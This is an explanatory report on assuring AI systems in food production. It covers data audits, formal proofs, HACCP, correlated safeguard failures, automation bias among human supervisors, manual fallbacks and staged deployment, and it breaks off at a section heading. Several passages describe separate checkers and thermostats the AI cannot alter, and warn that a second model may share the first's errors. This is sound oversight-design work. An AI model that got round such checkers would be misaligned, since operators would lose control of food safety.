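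An audit of the training data is therefore partly a review of the specification. An auditor can count the contaminated lots by product, line and season, and recheck a sample of the labels. If every contaminated lot came from one line, the model may only have learned to recognise that line. The audit can show that the data cover every condition on the auditor's list, but it can't check for a condition that nobody recorded, such as a change of spice supplier. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness. According to the committee, it relies on the training data varying in all the important ways, which nobody can check before use.

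Adversarial testing is a search for inputs that make the system fail. Testers could take real plant records and shift a temperature by two degrees, delete the swab results from one room, or pair a spotless cleaning log with a known contamination. One failure proves that the system has a weakness, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety because it depends on the testers' skill. The results also can't show how often the system would fail in normal use, because the testers chose the inputs.

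Records of similar systems can justify the assessor's starting belief and so reduce the number of clean trials needed. The reduction depends on how similar the systems are. For the Ariane 5 rocket, engineers reused guidance software that had worked well in Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which made one number too large for the software to handle, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996.

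Independent test sites provide evidence that does not come from the supplier alone. agrifoodTEF's *AI Validation for agrifood SMEs* describes a European catalogue of sites where small companies can test AI in conditions close to real use, including experimental farms, greenhouses, livestock and fish-farming facilities, food-processing plants and laboratories. Validation there also considers whether a tool is useful to the people who rely on it, since a tool can do well in technical tests and still not fit their work. A trial at such a site would strengthen the second row of the plant's case, but a processing plant in another country may differ from Line 1, and a trial of a few weeks would include very few natural contaminations.

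### What a proof about code covers

In *formal verification*, someone states exactly what a program must do or never do and writes a mathematical proof that it complies. A small trusted program then checks each step of the proof. Such a proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries. Formal verification used to take experts years, so most software went without it.

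The cost has now fallen sharply. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared code that programmers build into larger programs. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it took a few weeks.

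The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether anything breaks. For 239 of these programs, Claude proved that the program would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also patched bugs and found some that had gone unnoticed for years.

These proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer, with one type of chip, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. The software that a proved program runs on can also be faulty. The blogger kirancodes fuzz-tested a formally verified version of the compression software zlib and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

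For food, the bigger limitation is that a system can be proved not to crash and still release contaminated lots. A system that approved every lot might never crash, so it could satisfy such a proof. To prove that the system judges lots correctly, someone would first have to define exactly which combinations of swab results, room temperatures and cleaning times indicate contamination, and a plant that could write that definition would not need a learned model. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes a milder version of this problem in ordinary software, where someone must specify how a program should behave before AI can verify it, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen in use.

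Researchers can also prove some properties of a trained model, for instance that tiny changes to a picture will not change the model's answer. The National Academies committee, which described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, judged these methods "orders of magnitude behind" the best vision models and infeasible for foundation models, the very large models behind chatbots. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, so the limit on size may be loosening. But better proof-writing does not solve another problem the committee noted, which is that real changes, such as a change in the weather, often can't be described as simple changes to an image.

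In a food plant, formal proof is probably most useful for the small, fixed programs around the AI model. Engineers could prove, for example, that a pump controller never passes on a dose above its limit, whatever the AI requests.

### One component acts, another checks and a third takes over

The National Academies committee compares a vision model that classified 97% of pictures correctly on a standard benchmark with a common safety requirement of no more than one error in a billion. The model's error rate is 30 million times that limit. The comparison is rough because classifying pictures is a different task from running a machine safely. Still, the committee seems right that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone, so the rest of the system has to make up for the model's errors.

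One safeguard is to divide the work among three components. The AI does the job, a much simpler checker monitors it and can overrule it, and a simple fallback system takes over when the checker intervenes. Nobody can show that the AI is always right, but if the checker and the fallback are simple enough, engineers can test them thoroughly or prove that they work. The AI's worst mistakes should then do little harm.

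Suppose an AI controls the compressors in the plant's cold store to save electricity, and the food must stay below 5°C. If the room gets too warm, a separate thermostat with its own probe disconnects the AI and runs the compressors at full power. The AI has no connection that would let it change the thermostat's setting. If the room can warm by another half degree before the compressors take effect, the thermostat has to act before the room reaches 4.5°C. The food then stays cold enough however badly the AI performs, as long as the thermostat and compressors work.

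On a farm, the checker could be a valve that can't deliver more than a set amount of fertiliser or pesticide per hectare. In the earlier maize example, a cap of 160 kg of nitrogen would have kept the yield-maximising system to the best amount, even though its goal was wrong. But a cap prevents only overdoses. Water used to wash salad also needs a minimum dose of disinfectant, and neither limit helps when the chemical is the wrong one. Wu's herbicide would probably have killed his sesame even at a normal dose, so he needed a check against a list of chemicals approved for the crop.

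Temperature limits and dosing caps check only what the AI does. The safety monitor template from Bloomfield and colleagues also has guards that check the system's surroundings and whether the system itself is working properly. In the cold store, one guard could detect a door left open, and another could detect that the AI had stopped receiving new readings.

The release system is much harder to check, because no instrument instantly shows whether a lot is contaminated. A simple program could refuse any lot with an incomplete cooking log, a recent positive swab on its line or a recipe that the supplier's tests didn't cover. But a lot could pass all these checks and still carry *Listeria* from the slicer. In IFT's *Getting the Data Right*, Hal King recommends "integrity gates", where a person or a second automated system verifies the AI's output before anyone acts on it.

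The release system does have a good fallback, since staff can leave a suspect lot in storage and test it. Fallbacks are often easier to provide in food production than in aviation, because stored food can wait but an aircraft has to keep flying. Some farm systems also have to keep running. If an AI stops ventilating a crowded poultry house, the birds can die of heat before anyone arrives, so the fallback has to start the fans automatically.

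The committee also suggests that a model could estimate its own uncertainty, so that other safeguards take over when its uncertainty is high. This is weaker than a separate checker because the estimate can be wrong when the model is wrong, as the crop-mapping model's stated confidence was.

### Hazard analysis and the kill step

Food companies around the world use *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP), a method that controls how food is made so that safety depends less on testing the finished product. Around 1960 the food company Pillsbury was making food for American astronauts, and found that testing enough of a batch to be confident in it would leave little to eat. It developed HACCP with NASA and the US Army to solve this problem.

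At a plant that cooks meat, the hazard analysis would identify bacteria on the raw meat as a danger. The plant then chooses a step where it can control that danger, called a critical control point, and sets a limit for that step. For cooking, the limit could be 70°C at the centre of the meat for two minutes. Staff monitor the temperature and recook or discard any meat that falls short. They also calibrate the probes, check that the whole plan is working and keep records.

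Cooking is a *kill step*, and scientists have validated it by measuring how quickly heat destroys bacteria. For *Listeria*, a standard approximation is

reduction in powers of ten = 3*t* × 10^((*T* − 70)/7.5)

where *t* is the time in minutes and *T* is the temperature in °C. Two minutes at 70°C gives a reduction of six powers of ten, which leaves about one survivor from a million bacteria. If the probe reads 2°C too high, the meat reaches only 68°C and about 570 survive. A kill step can therefore fail, but a second thermometer would reveal this fault. Cooking also works on every lot, so nobody has to know in advance which ones are contaminated.

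Some uses of AI leave this protection in place, while others remove it or come too late for it to help.

| Use of AI | What happens to the kill step | Result if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to take swabs | Unchanged | Staff may find a contaminated drain later |
| Adjusting the oven above a fixed minimum | Remains, with less margin | The separate minimum still prevents undercooking |
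| Judging from a camera whether meat is cooked | The AI replaces the temperature check | Undercooked meat moves on |
| Releasing sliced meat without hold-and-test | Remains, but comes before slicing | Meat contaminated during slicing reaches shops |
| Approving raw salad for sale | There was no kill step | Contaminated salad reaches shops |

The example plant is in the fourth row. Cooking kills bacteria that arrive on the raw meat, but *Listeria* from a slicer or drain can get onto the meat afterwards. The plant therefore has to check both that the kill step is still there and that a validated step comes after the last point where contamination can enter.

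The plant could add such a step by heating the sealed packs or putting them under very high pressure. The AI's misses would then matter much less. But if the plant later tried to save money by letting the AI choose which lots could skip the treatment, safety would again depend on the AI's judgement.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the plant keeps hold-and-test and ships a lot only if both the test and the AI pass it. The AI misses 1% of contaminated lots and the test misses 2%. Multiplying the two gives

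0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. With 100 contaminated lots a year, the plant would release one about every 50 years. But this calculation is valid only if the test does equally well on the lots that the AI misses and the lots that it catches.

The AI and the test on finished meat could fail together if they rely on the same laboratory. The AI uses the laboratory's swab results, so one bad batch of the material used to grow bacteria could make both the swabs and the meat look clean. If one in ten of the AI's misses has a cause that also makes the test miss the contamination, the plant would release about 1 in every 850 contaminated lots.

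Even safeguards with no equipment in common can struggle with the same cases. Suppose a tenth of contaminated lots carry very few bacteria, and all the misses occur among them. If the AI misses 10% of these lots and the test misses 20%, their overall miss rates are still 1% and 2%. Yet the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 1 in 500, ten times the first estimate.

| How the AI and the test are related | Contaminated lots that both miss | Time between releases at the plant |
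|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 5,000 | 50 years |
| One in ten AI misses also defeats the test | About 1 in 850 | 8 to 9 years |
| Both struggle with the same tenth of lots | 1 in 500 | 5 years |
| The test misses everything the AI misses | 1 in 100 | 1 year |

The plant can't tell whether the first row is right by counting joint misses, because that would take about 150 years without one. It has to examine what each safeguard needs to work and look for any needs they share.

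Ariane 5 had a backup guidance computer, but it ran the same software as the main one and failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. A shared sensor can cause a similar failure. If the cold-store thermostat used the AI's own probe and that probe read too low, both would receive the wrong temperature and the thermostat would not act. A separate probe would solve that problem, but if one supplier could update both the AI and the thermostat over the same network, a faulty update or an attacker could still disable both.

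A second AI model can check the first cheaply and examine the same complicated evidence, but it may also make the same mistakes. Tan cites work by Goel and colleagues which found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Better models may therefore make fewer errors while becoming less useful as checks on one another. A supervisor who sees only the AI's summary of a batch has a similar problem, because the summary will omit anything missing from the AI's data.

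Keeping both the AI and hold-and-test is still worthwhile. Even if they tend to miss the same lots, together they release 1 in 500 contaminated lots, compared with 1 in 50 for the test alone. But the plant shouldn't claim 1 in 5,000 in its safety case unless someone can explain why the test would catch the lots the AI is most likely to miss.

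## Human supervision and working without the AI

Keeping hold-and-test alongside the AI requires money and storage space, so a plant may prefer having a person check the AI's decisions. Many people in the food industry find this reassuring. Participants in work by the FSA Science Council, which advises the UK's Food Standards Agency, consistently wanted to keep a "human in the loop". They saw AI as something like a co-worker that should not replace human oversight of critical decisions.

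How much the person adds depends on how often they notice that the AI is wrong. The example plant produces 100,000 lots in ten years. At its contamination rate, an AI that misses 1% of contaminated lots would wrongly release 10 lots in that time.

| Who decides | Contaminated lots released per 100,000 lots |
|---|---|
| Hold-and-test | 20 |
| AI alone | 10 |
| AI with a supervisor who catches 30% of its errors | 7 |
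| AI with a supervisor who catches 90% of its errors | 1 |

The supervisor who catches 30% of the AI's errors may once have caught 90%, before years of correct answers made close checking seem pointless. The plant would struggle to notice the decline, because the supervisor would sign the same forms as before and the AI wrongly approves only about one lot a year, compared with some 9,900 that it approves correctly.

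Even the 30% figure depends on the supervisor having evidence to judge by. Nobody can see *Listeria* on a slice of ham, so a supervisor can catch the AI's errors only with information the AI doesn't have, such as that the cleaning crew was two people short the night before.

### Why better automation is harder to supervise

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead a supervisor to approve a contaminated lot because the AI passed it, or to overlook a dirty drain because the AI raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

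*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It describes chemical plants and aircraft in which designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both jobs.

Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice. After years of watching, an operator who used to run the process by hand may be a beginner again, and will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone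 to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Good automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose the example plant's cold store has a slow refrigerant leak. The AI keeps the room at 4°C by running the compressors longer each day, so nobody notices the leak until the compressors are running all the time and can't compensate any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic controls to detect unusual adjustments and to fail obviously.

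Later evidence supports her main point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A supplier that lowers its AI's miss rate may therefore also lower the share of misses that the supervisor catches. If the AI's misses fell from 10 to 5 per 100,000 lots while the supervisor's catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, contaminated lots released would rise from 1 to 3.5 per 100,000.

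Some of Bainbridge's concerns matter less for food release, because a doubtful lot can wait in storage. But the supervisor still needs to know how to recognize one. Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators were running the automated systems of the time, using skills their successors would never acquire. Similarly, the first people to supervise a release AI will probably have spent years on hold-and-test, but their replacements may never have investigated a positive result.

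### Whether people reject wrong advice

Some of the most relevant recent experiments have involved doctors. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers left the advice unaltered for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases for the other half.

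*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the rest can't have been misled by it. The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough protection, but it had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

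Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

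Some groups seem to defer to AI less than others. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a military target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance than similar members of the public who had done the same task, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may explain the difference, although the researchers say they can't prove it. Everyone in the study also answered before seeing the advice, unlike a supervisor who only reviews the AI's decisions.

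Many laboratory studies probably exaggerate automation bias because their participants have little reason to care. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies reviewed found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. So did three of the nine, and the evidence of bias in those three was much weaker.

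A plant can't assume that its own experts will do as well. Wrong advice was common in these experiments, and the misled doctors received it in half their cases, while the plant's supervisor would see it about once a year. The supervisor's catch rate could be anywhere between the two rates in the table, or outside that range.

Loss of skill may weaken human supervision, because people who are unsure of their own judgement rely more on the AI's. In an experiment with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident.

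### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

One remedy is to show the supervisor how the AI reached its decision. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall answer. Others also saw an explanation, the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the written specifications, or all of these.

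| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate conclusions added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The fuller displays mostly made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was usually right, so their overall accuracy rose even though they caught fewer of its errors. The drop in rejections was statistically clear for the separate conclusions but not for the explanations alone. Accepting every answer would have made people right 75% of the time, which is more often than any of the four groups managed.

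The separate conclusions did the most harm when they agreed. People then rejected only 25% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall answer. The researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was no sign of correctness, and both conclusions came from the same model. Seeing conflicting conclusions made almost no difference to what people did. A release system that displayed "swab analysis: safe" and "cleaning analysis: safe" could mislead a supervisor in the same way, by making two outputs from one model look like independent evidence.

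The format of an AI's explanation can matter more than whether it gives one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working without AI. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were about as accurate as those without AI. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, the list group still agreed with it in 63–80% of cases, compared with 25–31% for radiologists who saw a single answer.

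Part of the benefit from step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate answers, since the AI was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a plain answer. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format.

People seem to benefit most from explanations they can check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A release supervisor would find "the model found no pattern associated with contamination" nearly useless, but could confirm "no swab result from the slicer since Tuesday" in a minute and act on it.

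Warnings can work if they use evidence from outside the model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier design with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and a score based on the average rating from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

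That result probably overstates how well the traffic light works. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. But language models often share the errors they make on their own, and a green light on a shared mistake would give the supervisor one more reason to approve the lot. The researchers also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

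### Keeping supervisors effective

One way to prevent deference is to make supervisors record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that this reduces over-reliance but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. But *AI Watchdog* mentions a study of 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent, in which three measures meant to interrupt automatic acceptance all failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

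Having supervisors decide first on every lot would also use up most of the labour that the AI was supposed to save. The example plant could instead have them do this for a few randomly chosen lots a day. That would do little to catch the AI's rare misses directly, but it would give supervisors regular practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators such practice by having them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

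The plant can test whether supervisors notice errors by inserting some deliberately. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice, and argue that these should become standard practice. If the plant inserted 20 false approvals over a year, a supervisor who catches 90% of errors would find about 18 of them, and one who catches 30% would find about six. The plant would have to wait about 20 years to learn as much from the AI's real errors.

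The plant should test supervisors with false records rather than contaminated food, and a separate block should stop the lot from leaving if the supervisor misses the false record. The planted errors also need to vary in difficulty. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that they believed an AI had taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The participants caught 82% of the errors with a mistyped number but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A plant that tested its staff only with obvious mistakes would therefore overestimate how many errors they catch.

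Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by artificially making the computer fail more often, because the operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted errors carry some of the same risk, which the plant could reduce by telling staff afterwards which errors were tests and publishing the AI's real record separately. Hunter and colleagues' idea is still a proposal, and nobody seems to have shown that such drills keep a food plant's supervisors alert for years.

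Workload is easier to control. At 250 working days a year, the example plant makes 40 lots a day, so one supervisor has 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. If the company puts the same person in charge of ten plants, the time per lot falls to 72 seconds, only a little longer than Beck's participants spent on a single table of numbers. In *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory experiment by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, people under heavier workloads were more willing to take an algorithm's advice. There were roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. Taking the advice improved decisions when the algorithm was good, so it was often a sensible response to pressure, but a supervisor who only has time to agree with the AI provides no additional check on it.

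Supervisors also need the authority to hold a lot or stop the line without being punished. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The experimental support for this is indirect. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. They also made fewer needless corrections, so their accuracy didn't suffer. In a food plant, however, a needless hold takes up shelf space, while a missed one can make people ill. A plant discourages people from holding lots, the decision they most need to feel free to make, if a hold requires a long form and an argument with the production manager while approval takes one click.

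Paying for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and it made no real difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, though they also rejected more correct answers. A plant could reasonably put sceptics in charge of approvals, provided they can hold lots that the AI has passed but can't release lots that it has blocked. Lots they held by mistake would then need extra storage and testing.

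### Keeping food moving when the AI is off

Even an excellent supervisor needs a way to keep working once the AI is switched off. The example plant would have to go back to hold-and-test, which requires staff who know the procedure, a laboratory and storage for the food. If each result takes three days, the plant needs room for 120 lots to make its usual 40 a day. If it gave up most of its cold storage after the AI arrived and now has room for only 40 lots, it can make about 13 a day, a third of its normal output. The manager would then be under strong pressure to switch the AI back on before anyone had found the fault.

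Spare capacity that is enough for one plant may be far too little if many plants need it at once. If 100 plants had to switch off the same AI on the same morning, a laboratory that could handle one plant's extra 40 lots a day would receive 4,000.

Food distribution also often depends on digital approval. In *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable*, an analysis of the UK food system, Alzuhair (2026) explains that when a digital system can't confirm a shipment, nobody can release, insure, sell or legally distribute it, even if the food is good and already loaded on a lorry. The ransomware attack on JBS similarly halted plants that still had their animals, staff and buildings.

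Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, describes a hypothetical longer failure. Approval systems freeze and drivers wait for release codes. Within days the digital records no longer match what is on the shelves. After about 72 hours staff have to take over manually, but their employers have scrapped the paper procedures and stopped training anyone to use them. Alzuhair calls this "a stress test rather than a prediction", and the 72-hour figure is part of the scenario, not a measurement of how long companies can cope. The loss of skills is plausible for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Alzuhair wants companies to hold regular drills in overriding their systems.

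Working manually has limits that training can't remove. In the Farmers Weekly article *How vulnerable is Britain's food system to cyberattack?*, Tom Southall of the Cold Chain Federation, a trade body for refrigerated storage and transport, says staff in a small warehouse might work around a failure for a few hours. He says staff can no longer do this in an automated distribution centre with tens of thousands of pallets, because software tracks every pallet and directs the forklifts. The largest sites therefore need a fallback at other warehouses with spare space and different software.

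Britain's chilled food supply may have little room to absorb disruption. Southall estimates that most of the country's chilled food passes through 100 to 200 cold stores, run by at most 40 or 50 companies. He thinks the system can often adapt when one company is attacked, but that losing four or five key suppliers at once would quickly affect what shops have on their shelves.

Paper records can still allow a partial service. A warehouse that prints a nightly list of its stock, with locations and expiry dates, could at least find the baby formula and the hospital meals the next morning. The list goes out of date with every lorry that leaves, so staff would have to mark each movement by hand and enter it later. They also need to agree in advance who may approve a shipment without the system, or food will stay in the lorry while managers look for someone willing to sign.

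Manual controls are useful only if they don't depend on the failed system. A cold store needs a thermostat that staff can set at the wall without logging in, and a thermometer they can read themselves. Rami Riashy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Farmers Weekly of hearing about a grain trailer whose temperature readings somebody had manipulated. The operators believed the grain was cool until it spoiled.

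Drills show whether these arrangements work. The example plant could run one shift a month without the AI and record how many lots it processed, how many mistakes staff made and which supposedly manual steps needed the network. A night shift would be a better test than a weekday morning, when the most experienced people are probably on site.

### Measuring how dependent infrastructure has become

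Governments know little about how many companies could work without their AI systems. *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, by the research organisation RAND Europe, describes a project with the UK government's AI Security Institute to fill this gap. RAND Europe says no widely adopted method exists for assessing how AI affects infrastructure's ability to withstand and recover from disruption.

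The project is developing indicators of how much a sector uses AI, what makes that use fragile and how well prepared companies are to recover. Possible sources of fragility include reliance on a few suppliers and the loss of workers' skills. The researchers are combining published material with interviews, surveys, workshops and scenario exercises. They are collecting detailed evidence on energy and water, and also analysing food and telecommunications. RAND Europe's account of the project includes no findings yet.

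Keeping use and preparedness separate seems right, because a company that uses AI everywhere but can work without it may be safer than one that uses it in a single place and can't. Surveys may measure preparedness poorly, though, because a manager who has never switched the system off can honestly but wrongly report that the plant has a manual fallback. For food companies, more useful indicators would be the date of the last full shift without the AI, the share of normal output the site achieved, and how many of the people who ran that shift still work there.

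## Widening use in stages

A plant that can still work without its AI is well placed to try the AI cautiously. This matters because the best evidence about a system comes from using it, but nobody should rely on a system without evidence. *Staged deployment* eases this problem by widening a system's use step by step, taking each step only if the results of the last one support it. The early steps need little evidence because the AI can do little harm, and they supply the evidence for the later ones.

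### From shadow running to wider control

Suppose ten of the 100 plants in the earlier example try the release system together. They make 100,000 lots a year, of which 1,000 are contaminated. They begin with *shadow running*, in which the AI makes decisions that staff record and compare but don't act on. Hold-and-test still determines what ships, so the AI's mistakes can't affect consumers.

Shadow running also gives the plants an unusually clear record. Once people act on a decision, they often can't tell whether it was right. Salako and Muhammad give the example of an automated car that brakes. A safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. If staff destroyed every lot the AI blocked, they would never learn which ones were clean. In shadow running, they get a laboratory result for every lot. They should record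 the AI's decision before that result arrives, along with the software version, the product and the data the AI received.

Ten plants together produce enough contaminated lots that the AI can miss some and still pass. If it misses no more than 12 of the 1,000 contaminated lots in a year of shadow running, the plants can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below the 2% rate of hold-and-test. An AI with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time. The plants would still need the more sensitive reference test described earlier.

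A plan for the ten plants might look like this.

| Step | Condition for starting | Data collected | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The AI has passed the supplier's tests and receives complete records | The AI's decision and a laboratory result for every lot | A 13th miss within the year |
| Advice only | No more than 12 misses in 1,000 contaminated lots | Staff decisions before and after they see the advice | Staff take fewer swabs or catch fewer planted errors |
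| Control within limits | Staff have completed a shift without the AI, and separate checks can block a lot | A laboratory result for every lot, after it ships | 20 misses in a year, or three in a week |
| Wider control | A full year at the previous step, and shadow running at each new plant | Tests on a random sample of lots, compared across plants | Any plant or product exceeds its own limit |

The advice step tests the staff as much as the AI, because people may become less careful once they can see its answers. In the third step, the AI releases one product without waiting for the laboratory, but the laboratory still tests every lot. If a result comes back positive three days later, the plant can recall the lot before shops have sold most of it. Hold-and-test would produce twenty misses in a year. An AI that misses 1% would reach twenty in about one year out of 300, while one that misses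 4% would reach it in about six months.

The choice of what to count also matters. California used to make companies report every time a test driver switched off a car's automated mode. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles says it dropped this count because it gave no meaningful insight into safety and included routine precautions. Companies now report cases where a driver takes over because the system failed. A plant that counted every cautious override as an AI error would make the same mistake, and might discourage staff from overriding the AI.

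### How far a clean record reaches

How much each stage widens the use of an AI system should depend on the system's record so far. Engineers call this *confidence bootstrapping*. A little confidence is enough to justify limited use, and a good record from that use justifies more.

Aviation offers an example. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the entire life of an aircraft type, which could mean 100 million to a billion flights, but tests before certification may supply only about 1,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain why certification can still be reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and *f* the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is

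*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *p* is 90% and *f* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is about 99% over 1,000 flights but only 90% over 100 million. At certification, regulators need only enough confidence to cover, say, a small fleet's first six months. If nothing fails, those flights add to the evidence for flying more aircraft over the next six months. Rushby and colleagues offered this as an account of how certification already works, and proposed checking it with certifiers.

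Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned the idea into a method for automated vehicles. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that a system has a chosen probability of completing without a mishap. An assessor who starts out 67% sure that a system has no dangerous fault can be 90% confident that it will run without a mishap for as long again as it already has. One who starts out 80% sure can have the same confidence for three times as long. In one example, a single test car drives for a month, three cars drive the next month and nine the month after. The fleet has then driven for 13 vehicle-months and has a horizon of 39, which nine cars would use up in 4.3 months.

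A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In another of their examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month, and the horizon drops to ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

The example plant can begin from ignorance, using the earlier prediction formula. After 30,000 lots without a miss, the chance that the next 3,300 also pass without one is

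30,001 / 33,301 ≈ 90%

One plant takes four months to make 3,300 lots, ten plants take 12 days, and 100 plants take little more than a day. Each step is a ninth as long as the record before it, so doubling the record takes six or seven steps. Although each step has a 90% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is about half.

Stronger evidence from before the trial permits longer steps. The supplier says the release AI misses 1% of contaminated lots, so it would be unreasonable to assume that the AI has no dangerous fault. But Bishop and colleagues also describe a version of their method for systems whose failure rate is probably below a small limit. The table shows that version applied to the plant, with a limit of one miss in 1,000 contaminated lots.

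| Belief before the 30,000 lots | Next step with a 90% chance of no miss | Time at one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% confident that the AI is within the limit | 2,300 lots | 3 months |
| Ignorance (every failure rate equally likely) | 3,300 lots | 4 months |
| 50% confident | 5,700 lots | 7 months |
| 90% confident | 9,500 lots | 11 months |
| Certain | 10,500 lots | Just over a year |

The step in the 10% row is shorter than the step under ignorance because the method assumes the worst about the other 90%. Even certainty allows a step of only about a year, since an AI at the limit would still miss one contaminated lot in every 100,000 lots made.

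These figures hold only if there are no misses, and Bishop and colleagues say that a single mishap would completely undermine the confidence their method provides. A zero-miss standard suits rare disasters better than ordinary misses, which also happen about twice a year at each plant under hold-and-test. For these, a fixed allowance such as the plan's 20 a year makes more sense.

### Capping the harm from one fault

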